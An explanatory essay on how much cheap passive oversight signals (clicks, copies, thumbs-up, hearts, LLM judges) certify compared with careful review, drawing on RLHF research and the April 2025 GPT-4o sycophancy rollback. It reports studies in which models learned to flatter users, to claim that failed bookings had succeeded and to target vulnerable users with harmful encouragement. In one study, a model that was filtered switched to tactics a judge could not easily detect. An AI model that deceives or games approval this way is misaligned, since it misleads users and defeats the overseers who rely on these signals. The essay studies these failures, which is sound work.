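# Does cheap passive oversight vouch for less than careful deliberate oversight?

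## What it means for an oversight signal to vouch for something

People who build and use AI systems steer them largely through approval and disapproval. A paid rater picks the better of two answers, a user presses a thumbs-up, a programmer lets a coding agent run a command, or a second AI model grades the first one's work. Each of these judgments is an oversight signal when someone uses it to train a system, release it or permit its work. A signal can cost a fraction of a cent or require an afternoon of an expert's time. It is hard to tell from the expense alone whether the more expensive signals are better evidence, and what they are evidence of.

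A law firm has an AI system summarise a forty-page lease, and the file shows the summary marked "approved". A solicitor may have read the lease and the summary side by side, a clerk may have cleared the summary in two seconds along with sixty others, or the firm's software may have passed it to another language model, which returned a yes. The word in the file is the same in each case, but it supports different conclusions. If the summary had left out the break clause, the solicitor would probably have noticed, so her approval is a reason to think the clause is there. The clerk would have approved the summary either way, so his approval gives little reason to think so. How much the other model's approval supports that conclusion depends on whether it had the lease or only the summary, what its instructions were, and whether it tends to misread leases in the same way as the first model.

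A deliberate signal, such as the solicitor's approval, comes from examining something in order to judge it. The clerk's approval is passive because nobody deliberated over the summary. Some passive signals aren't meant as judgements, but developers can still treat a copied paragraph or a closed tab as a verdict on an answer.

### Where the signals go

Training uses the most oversight signals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert (2026) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect preference labels, each recording which of two outputs a rater judged better, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well, using the reward model in place of the raters.

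The fitting step usually relies on a formula for paired comparisons, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores enters, and this limits what even a perfect rater's label can vouch for. Both answers in a pair may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and the model can still learn from the comparison. The label is evidence that A beats B. It is no evidence that A is fit to use.

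Developers also use oversight signals, such as test scores, to decide whether to release a system. Many of these scores now come from LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare outputs. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists benchmark grading among the routine uses of such judges, along with filtering training data, supplying rewards and monitoring deployed systems.

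Another oversight signal is permission to act. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a terminal or a browser, may stop and ask before it deletes a file or sends a payment. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found such approval prompts in 15 production systems, which puts them among the most widely deployed safeguards in the industry. One careless approval can let an agent delete a database, whereas in training one careless label among a hundred thousand barely changes a reward model. A mistake that most raters share, though, will shape everything the model learns.

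### Approval as evidence

According to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), a claim is well tested to the extent that it has passed a test that "probably would have found flaws, were they present". Almost the same standard applies to oversight. To certify something is to give evidence of a stated strength that a stated property holds. Someone who knows only that a summary was "approved" can't tell whether it is accurate, complete or merely polite, or how likely an inaccurate summary would have been to get the same mark.

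The strength depends on three numbers. Let d be the fault rate, the share of items that are faulty before anyone checks. Let c be the catch rate, the share of faulty items that the check flags, and f the false alarm rate, the share of sound items that it flags. Approved items are then of two sorts: faulty ones that the check missed, which make up d(1−c) of the total, and sound ones that it let through, which make up (1−d)(1−f). So the chance that an approved item is faulty is

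d(1−c) / [d(1−c) + (1−d)(1−f)]

Suppose 2% of items are faulty, so that a batch of 10,000 holds 200 faults.

| Check | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Faulty items approved | Sound items flagged | Faulty share of approved items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Flags nine in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 20 | 8,820 | 2.0% |
| Weak | 10% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 1.8% |
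| Strong | 90% | 5% | 20 | 490 | 0.2% |

The random check has the same catch rate as the strong one but provides no evidence, so a catch rate can't be interpreted on its own. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, incorporates this into her requirement that a test should probably find evidence against a claim "just if" the claim is false. An approval multiplies the odds of a fault by (1−c)/(1−f), whatever those odds were beforehand. The weak check multiplies them by 0.91, the strong one by 0.11, and the two useless ones by exactly 1.

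A low fault rate can hide the fact that the clerk isn't reading the summaries. If only one summary in a thousand is faulty, his unread approvals will be right 99.9% of the time, and the firm may come to regard him as a reliable reviewer. Mayo distinguishes claims that are highly probable from claims that have been highly probed, and the clerk's summaries are only highly probable. His approval record would look just as good the week before the AI system got worse.

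Uchii (2001), in *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, objects to Mayo's definition because a tester can't work out how improbable a pass would be "if the claim were false" without saying how it is false, and so must know the alternatives in advance. He reads Mayo's considered view as requiring the test to be severe against each alternative separately. For oversight, this means that each catch rate applies only to a particular kind of fault. A reviewer who spots nine in ten wrong dates may spot no missing clauses, and nobody can give a catch rate for a kind of fault they haven't thought of.

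### Price and attention

A more expensive oversight signal does not always reflect more care. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of an AI label at less than a cent. Yet a model supplying labels, as in the AI-feedback variant of RLHF, now commonly writes out its reasoning before it chooses, while the human may have glanced at both answers and picked the longer one. A senior official's signature costs even more, and the official may not have read the document. The organisation sometimes wants the signature so that it has someone to hold responsible, which is reasonable but has no bearing on whether the document is sound.

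### Five questions to put to a signal

Catch rates are seldom known, so people usually have to estimate them from how the signal was produced. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power over it, epistemic access to the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three questions below restate those conditions more plainly. The other two are about how the source of the signal is related to the system being judged.

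1. Could the source have seen the fault?
2. Did it look?
3. Would it have said so?
4. Does it err independently of the system?
5. Does training push the system to please it?

Effort helps only if a reviewer has access to what she needs to check. A reviewer who has the summary but not the lease can't catch an omission, however long she studies the page. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, with a reward model scoring the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found that the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the story, so it could score how persuasive an argument sounded but not whether it was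 true.

Records can partly show whether a reviewer looked at what they approved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) asks firms that rely on human approval for the time each approval took, the rates of edits and rejections, and the results of tests with planted faults, which are deliberately wrong proposals that the software blocks before they can do harm. If the approvals are a formality, the agent is in effect more autonomous than the firm's policy states. A two-second approval of a forty-page lease shows that the reviewer didn't read it, but a twenty-minute approval doesn't show that they did, since they may have been doing something else.

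A reviewer can also see a fault, or half see it, and let it pass. Some reviewers lack the power to stop anything, and others have reasons not to try. Silence can also be rational. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to this kind of work. The theory separates a checker's ability to tell faulty from sound items from the threshold at which the checker objects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the best threshold as the odds that an item is sound, multiplied by the stakes of judging a sound item correctly and divided by the stakes of judging a faulty one correctly. At a 2% fault rate, the odds are 49 to 1. With equal stakes, a reviewer should therefore object only when what she sees is at least 49 times as likely in a faulty item as in a sound one. On the theory's usual assumption of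 bell-shaped noise, the weak check in the table would catch about 27% of faults instead of 10% if the same person, with the same ability to tell faulty from sound items, tolerated false alarms on 5% of sound items.

The threshold can also become too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of 4,551 judgements on compliance tasks, found that elaborate records of how the work had been done led susceptible AI overseers to confidently reject correct work. The records did not make overseers miss errors, so a study that counted only missed errors would not have detected the problem.

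Independence matters most when one AI checks another, because agreement between two models may mean that both are right or that both have made the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues write the rate at which two models accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Say the checker accepts 10% of false claims and the model under review accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. If they overlap as far as possible, both accept 5%. In the language of catch rates, the same checker stops 90% of the other model's errors in one case and none in the other. Its accuracy on claims in general is identical in both, so a catch rate measured on somebody else's mistakes may mean very little.

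The measured overlap in models' errors is substantial. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that pairs accepted the same false claim about 13% of the time, based on their text answers. Pairing models from different families, a common remedy, lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%, under one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activations. These models judged fixed claims, and errors may correlate more when one model grades what another wrote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines that use and reports that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct whenever it shared the mistake. Using more capable models may not solve this, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors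 grow more alike as models improve.

A catch rate measured today can fall once the signal becomes a training target, because training reinforces whatever earns approval, including faults the source tends to miss. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this for agreement with a user's false beliefs. If raters lean towards answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreement above correction. When the agreeing answers have the higher average reward, even weak optimisation produces more of them. The effect is close to zero when the original model almost never agrees with the falsehood, because there is little to amplify.

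Evidence from human checkers is less reliable. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge answers about the stories, and after RLHF against a general reward model, the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 53% to 30%. But the training setup cut the stories so short that Chandna and colleagues estimate 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. When they restored the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the gaming of the reward model disappeared. They did not rerun the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment cannot show how strongly that incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF.

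### The case for each answer

One argument that cheap passive signals vouch for less starts from the purpose of experiments. In a passage that Uchii quotes, Mayo describes an experiment as a way of getting more out of data than one would "if one passively came across them". The solicitor knows where leases go wrong and looks there. Nobody designed the clerk's click, or a user's closed tab, to change when there is a fault, so the catch rate could be as low as zero. A million clicks that would have come with or without a fault still multiply the odds by 1, so quantity doesn't help. Cheap signals are also the ones that developers can afford to train against, so they receive most of the training that lowers catch rates.

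The opposing case is that a weak check can cover more actions than a strong one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as impossible for people to approve every action an agent takes on a long task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that a limited amount of expensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may not prevent rare failures. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the budget allows careful review of 100. A random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including the dangerous action, and the strong check above would then catch it 90% of the time, so the overall chance of catching it is 0.9%. The weak check, run on all 10,000 actions, has a 10% chance of flagging the dangerous one and also flags about 100 harmless ones. Sending everything it flags to the careful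 reviewer would use roughly the same budget and be ten times as likely to find the danger as random review.

About 24 independent weak checks can also lower the odds of a fault as much as one strong check does, though together they would flag a fifth of the sound items. But independence is hard to get. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine frontier AI judges provide about as much independent information as two votes. According to the Google DeepMind paper, cheap judges will also probably be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

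## Clicks and conversational reactions as labels

Search engine developers were training on passive signals long before chatbots based on language models existed. When someone searches for a bus route map, skips the first two results and clicks the third, the click can serve as a label. This is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as clicking, copying, rephrasing or leaving that someone else later interprets as a judgement. Implicit feedback is plentiful and costs almost nothing to collect, but the person who clicked didn't intend to rate anything.

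### What a click is evidence of

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded the eye movements of Cornell undergraduates while they answered ten questions with Google. In the second phase, a server between the students and Google showed some students the results in the usual order, some the top two results swapped, and some the whole page, typically ten results, in reverse. None of the students suspected anything. Separately, judges ordered the same results by how promising the title and snippet looked. Usable recordings came from only 16 students, five of them in the reversed condition.

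The students did respond to relevance. On reversed pages they looked further down, and the average position they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But reversing a page of ten moves a result from around position 2.66 to around 8.3, so the students had mostly settled for something nearer the top. In a later analysis of the same experiments, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) found that the clicked results were also slightly worse. Their average rank in the judges' ordering worsened from 2.10 to 2.45. The log doesn't distinguish a click on a good result from a click on the least bad of a poor set.

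Position affected clicks even among results the students had looked at. They viewed the top two about equally often but clicked the top one far more. The published counts for the normal and swapped pages, added together, give a rough idea of how informative those clicks were. Students clicked the top result and not the second in 34 of the 64 cases where the judges preferred the top result, and in 15 of the 56 where the judges preferred the second. A lone click on the top result therefore about doubles the odds that it is the better of the two. Students clicked only the second result in 2 of those 64 cases and 9 of those 56, so a lone click there multiplies the odds that the second is better by about five. That estimate rests on only eleven clicks, but it is plausible that these clicks are more informative, because people tend to click the top result anyway, while clicking only the second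 means passing over the one Google recommended.

Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is poor evidence that a page is good, but fairly good evidence that it is better than the results the user skipped. Since people mostly read down the list, someone who clicks the third result without clicking the second has probably seen the second and decided against it. Their rule therefore records only a preference for the clicked result over the skipped ones above it. These preferences matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, compared with 89.5% agreement between two judges, and the match was similar (83%) when the results were shown in reverse order. As with preference labels in RLHF, the preferred result may still be useless.

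Another rule shows how a passive signal can look more accurate than it is. It treated a clicked result as better than the one just below it, and on normal pages it agreed with the judges 84% of the time. But Google's order was usually right already, so the rule would have agreed with the judges 62% of the time even if users had always clicked the first link. On reversed pages, agreement fell to 70%.

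Students clicked nothing for about 40% of the queries in the second phase. A missing click is ambiguous, since a snippet sometimes answers the question. But when students rephrased the query and then clicked a result, Joachims and colleagues found that the judges preferred that result to the top two results of the abandoned search about 84% of the time.

### Silence, and answers that nobody copies

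Chatbots give developers fewer clicks. Users seldom follow the links in an answer, and only 1–3% press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to figures cited by Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. The remaining signals include copying or sharing an answer, but users do neither with most answers.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the statistical problem as Y = Y* × T. Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if the user is disposed to react, and Y is 1 if the log shows that the user copied the answer. A copy requires both, so a missing copy doesn't establish that the user disliked the answer, since a satisfied user may have read it and moved on.

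Some kinds of answer also attract more reactions than others, a problem known as selection bias. Wang and colleagues note that people often paste a good answer to a factual question into a document, but rarely copy anything from open conversation. Suppose that half the answers of each kind are good, and that users copy 60% of the good factual answers, 5% of the good conversational ones, and no bad ones. An uncopied factual answer then has a 29% chance of being good, so not being copied is modest evidence that it is bad. An uncopied conversational answer has a 49% chance, barely below the original 50%. A developer who counted every uncopied answer as bad would record success rates of 30% for factual answers and 2.5% for conversational ones. A reward model fitted to those labels would score factual answers far above conversational ones, although both were good equally often.

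Wang and colleagues address this by training two estimators together, one for whether users like an answer and one for whether they are inclined to react to it. Each uncopied answer then counts as partly liked and partly disliked, in proportions that are updated as the estimators train. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety ratings, the resulting reward model accounted for 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked. However, Wang and colleagues simulated the copying by hiding labels from datasets of explicit ratings, and their simulated users never copy a bad answer.

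The method has another problem that better data of the same kind would not fix. A log of copies shows only how often users both like an answer and copy it. A 30% copy rate could mean that users like half the answers and copy 60% of those, or that they like 30% and copy them all. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the estimated proportions are correct, but without further assumptions the log can't show that they are. Checking would require asking at least some of the silent users what they thought.

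Chang and colleagues recorded how people read answers from language models. Fifty-nine paid workers asked the models 1,336 questions while a webcam tracked their eyes and the website logged their mouse movements. In about half the tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side and said which they preferred. Models trained on the text alone predicted that choice correctly about 55% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma-4 31B, which were not trained on the pairs, were right 53% and 55% of the time. With mouse and gaze data, accuracy rose to 64%. People tended to read to the end of answers they liked, and on long answers the mouse data showed how far they had scrolled.

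The gain may be smaller than it looks, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset, including the parts they later tested on. With all features, accuracy was 61%. The classifier also had to be trained on hundreds of cases in which workers had stated their preferences, so this passive signal depended on deliberate labels. Chang and colleagues also warn that their results could encourage companies to track users' mouse and eye movements without consent.

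### Learning every night from users' reactions

A written reaction contains more information than a click, but people are often polite about failure. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, examined what happens when a small language model keeps learning from such reactions and nobody checks the results. In most of the experiments, the model bought things in a simulated web shop. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, software fine-tuned the model on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and the updated model was used the next day. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", some a year long, and compared five judges. Scores run from 0 to 100. The model started at about 13 and, without any training, scored 14 after two weeks.

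| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The benchmark's own record of the outcome | 63 |
| Stated verdict | A fixed rule that knows which kind of reaction the user chose, so never misreads one | 42 |
| Self | The model's reflection on its own work | 27 |
| Both | The same reflection, with the user's words added | 23 |
| Sense | A separate, unchanging model that reads the request and the reaction but never sees the result | 40, 23 and 45 in three successive versions |

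Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then lost most of the gain, even when they also heard from the user. In the year-long lives with the "both" judge, the average score peaked at 52 and ended at 5, while the single life with the oracle ended at 61. The comparison is imperfect because, with every judge except the oracle, the model also got a second try at failed tasks and was trained on the results.

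The first version of the sense worked with users who reacted plainly. For the second version, Kongsilp introduced users who behave more like people and sometimes give up politely. One of them asked for men's loafers in size 6.5, got nothing, thanked the model warmly for trying and left. The sense gave that reaction its top score, so the model learned from the failed attempt. Three of the five lives learned from one to three such thank-yous on the first night, fell to scores of 0–3 the next day and never recovered.

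These models had only a few lessons a night, so one bad lesson could do a lot of harm. Of the 20 lives that used some version of the sense, seven trained on a failed attempt during the first night, and six of those seven ended at 0–3.

Kongsilp's third version first checks whether the reaction judges the result. It misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. It also recognized fewer genuine approvals, accepting 59% of plain acceptances instead of 70%. One of its five lives still collapsed after a single misread give-up. The other four scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the oracle, then fell to 9–22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They were learning from about two attempts a day, while the oracle accepted about twenty. Kongsilp could not establish whether that scarcity caused the decline.

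Reading the user perfectly doesn't help when the user is mistaken. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. The customers' thanks were sincere and the sense read them correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by the larger of the two models tested fell from 23% to 4%. Lives with the oracle also fell, to 13%, so bad lessons don't explain the whole decline. The clearest gap was on airline tasks, where the oracle lives ended at 35% and the lives that learned from thanks ended at 2%.

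The conversations Kongsilp collected before any training suggest that thanks can be badly misleading. On retail tasks, the sense read approval after 50% of the successes and 6% of the failures, so approval multiplied the odds of success by about eight. On airline tasks, it read approval after 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so a thank-you was evidence of failure. One likely reason is that the correct response to some airline requests is a refusal, and customers rarely thank anyone for that. These rates are based on only 34 approvals in 292 conversations.

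All of these users were simulated, and real users may be more or less polite. In the web shop, "collapse" meant only that the model stopped pressing the buy button. Across 97 lives, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model can supply only failures. The first-night comparison is better evidence, because all the lives started from about the same level.

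### Whether a complaint improves the answer

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 conversations from two public collections and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of this feedback was negative, with users rephrasing the request, correcting a mistake, complaining or asking for clarification. Praise was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues found examples of users praising models for going along with improper requests. A developer who rewarded praised answers would also reward some of that compliance.

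Liu and colleagues then gave a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, the question, the answer that had drawn a complaint and the complaint, and had it write a new answer. For comparison, they also had it answer from the question alone. A reward model scored the answer informed by the complaint higher 48% of the time when given the complaint, and 19% of the time without it. They also trained two smaller models on these answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the informed answers were better training data in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users, they were worse in all four. Liu and colleagues concluded that such feedback is useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

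Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the evaluation instead in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. In their experiments, a model revised the same flawed answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without. This is a cleaner comparison than Liu and colleagues made, because their model with feedback was also given a weak model's failed answer and may have repeated some of its faults.

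Half of the design used planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took strong answers to 500 hard questions and had a model damage each answer in four ways, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial step. The model also wrote the complaint a user might make. The other half used 1,000 real complaints from ShareLM, a collection of open chat datasets. The researchers kept only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, so they excluded, for instance, a request to make a pasta recipe vegan.

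On the real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. Most of the improvement came from the content of the complaint. On planted errors, telling Gemini only that the answer was wrong raised its success rate by about three percentage points, while telling it how to fix the answer raised the rate by about nine.

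Don-Yehiya and colleagues next had an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions without seeing the feedback. When only the informed revision had resolved the complaint, the judge picked it in 34% of the 215 cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of the 274 from Qwen3-8B. But when a planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the undamaged one at least 96% of the time. Revisions that left an error uncorrected often had better style and formatting, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues think swayed the judge.

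The real-data figures are less reliable than they look, because an automatic check decided which revisions had resolved a complaint, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on 63 real cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 on planted errors. So some of the "decisive" cases probably weren't decisive, and the judge may have been right in some that count against it. The check also tests whether a revision does what the user said, which favours revisions written with access to the user's words. On the planted errors, which are a better test, the judge picked the corrected answer in 55% of the decisive cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 81% of those from Qwen3-8B, so it did struggle with the errors that a strong model could not fix alone.

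### When only the user knows

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that feedback supplies something missing from the models' own weights. In support, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions in which only one had fixed a planted error. It picked the corrected one 88% of the time on questions where it could fix the error unaided, and 72% on questions where it had needed the feedback. If a model more often misjudges fixes to errors it can't repair alone, more grading by the same model is a poor substitute for the user's remark.

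Users often know things that a judge can't. A programmer who pastes back an error message has run the code, which the judge has only read. A traveller who objects that she asked for Tuesday knows what she meant, and an expert reviewer can't tell better than she can whether an answer was what she wanted. But her thanks are much weaker evidence that the airline's database now holds the right booking, because she can't see the database.

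Some of these signals take work from the user but little from the developer. The programmer spent time running the code for her own reasons, and the developer gets the result without paying for it. Her complaint may be better evidence than the label of a paid rater who compared two answers without running either. A thank-you at the end of a chat or a click on the top result is often a habit and usually involves no such work.

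Kongsilp suggests training on what users do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. People don't return items out of politeness, and a return can reveal a fault that the buyer couldn't see when she said thank you. The drawback is delay, since a model trained every night might repeat the mistake for weeks before the first return.

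## Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each chatbot answer give developers a faster signal than returns or cancellations do. A thumbs-up explicitly expresses approval, but it is still a passive signal because it takes a second and requires no checking. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on these ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

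### From training to rollback

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that it usually tested many small adjustments to GPT-4o separately, then combined the promising ones into a single model. The April candidates included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The update also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the merits.

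The combined model then went through review and generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of users who kept the old one. The test users seemed to like the new model and were more likely to come back daily, according to employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each candidate before launch, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it decided to trust the users.

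OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious behaviour, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

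### What a thumbs-up certifies

A thumbs-up is good evidence that the user liked the answer at that moment. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to assess her business plan. She can tell whether the reply is clear and encouraging, but she may not know whether its estimate of the market is right. She may not find out for a year whether the advice was good for her. A thumbs-down is often more informative because, as OpenAI notes, it usually means something went wrong. But people can only object to faults they notice, and many are unlikely to object to flattery because they enjoy it.

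Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or take over personal decisions. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up at a higher rate than average. The conversations identified included some in which Claude confirmed theories of persecution or wrote messages for users to send word for word to a partner.

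Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts. This comparison is partly circular, because the classifier often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings. They hadn't discovered the error, so collecting their ratings later would not necessarily have helped.

The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic also warns that people who leave ratings may not be representative, and that ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad conversations.

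### Training on approval

A thumbs-up can be useful evidence that a model's answer is sound but become worthless once the model is trained on such ratings, even if users don't change how they rate. Suppose users approve of 80% of sound answers, 20% of plainly faulty ones and 90% of faulty ones that flatter them. A model trained on these ratings would learn to flatter users whenever it is wrong.

| Kind of answer | Thumbs-up rate | Share before training | Share after training |
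|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Faulty and plain | 20% | 28% | 0% |
| Faulty and flattering | 90% | 2% | 30% |

After training, approval rises from 63% to 83%, though the model is wrong just as often. A thumbs-up multiplied the odds that an answer was sound by about 3.2 before training. Afterwards it multiplies them by 0.9, so approval is slight evidence of a fault. The original ratings were informative largely because flattering errors were rare, and after training they were no longer rare. Shapira and colleagues tested a related prediction on several models and datasets and found that the advantage reward models gave to agreement predicted whether training would make a model more or less sycophantic.

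Meta measured this kind of change on real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of its chatbot can add a heart reaction to a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Across ten chatbot versions that hadn't been trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests.

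Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a model with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on hearts, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores were 4% and 16% lower. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the version with no weight on hearts to 2.0% and 2.8% in the other two, and the 0.3 version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who weren't leaving.

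The new models did get more hearts, so the predictor still worked in that sense, but the connection between hearts and quality weakened. Han and colleagues had generally found hearts and helpfulness to be positively correlated, yet training for more hearts lowered helpfulness scores. Some of that drop may have come from giving helpfulness a smaller share of the training effort. The scores were also another reward model's estimates, so they don't directly measure how much the answers helped people. The heart predictor itself was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

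### An early warning from simulated users

In 2024, before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when some users reward harmful answers, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then used the updated model to generate the next batch. They trained it with KTO, which suits thumbs ratings better than methods that require pairs of answers because it needs only individual good and bad examples.

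The conversations involved therapy-style support, travel bookings, politics and advice about risky behaviour. In the travel task, the booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the problem, and after training the model often said the booking had succeeded. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give them that encouragement, while responding appropriately to almost everyone else. This earned more approval than treating everyone well. The descriptions portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, but the effect also appeared without that cue.

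Williams and colleagues tested four versions of a safeguard in which GPT-4o-mini acts as a judge and removes harmful conversations before training. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the judge to recognise.

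Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely detected the change. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The experiment doesn't show how many real users would reward such answers, because Williams and colleagues built that tendency into the simulation. It does show that a small minority who reward such answers can be enough to train a model to give them, and that a high average rating does little to protect that minority.

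### Approval as evidence for release

OpenAI used user approval both to train the April model and to help decide whether to release it. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up will probably do well in an A/B test that counts them, whether it has become more useful or more flattering. The test could still catch a model that crashed or kept refusing reasonable requests. But it may have had almost no chance of catching sycophancy, and a sycophantic model may even have been more likely to pass than a sound one.

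Return visits had a similar weakness, because people may come back for the flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction later helps if users have by then discovered that the advice was bad, but flattered users who never discover this may stay satisfied for years.

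### Should OpenAI have trusted its testers?

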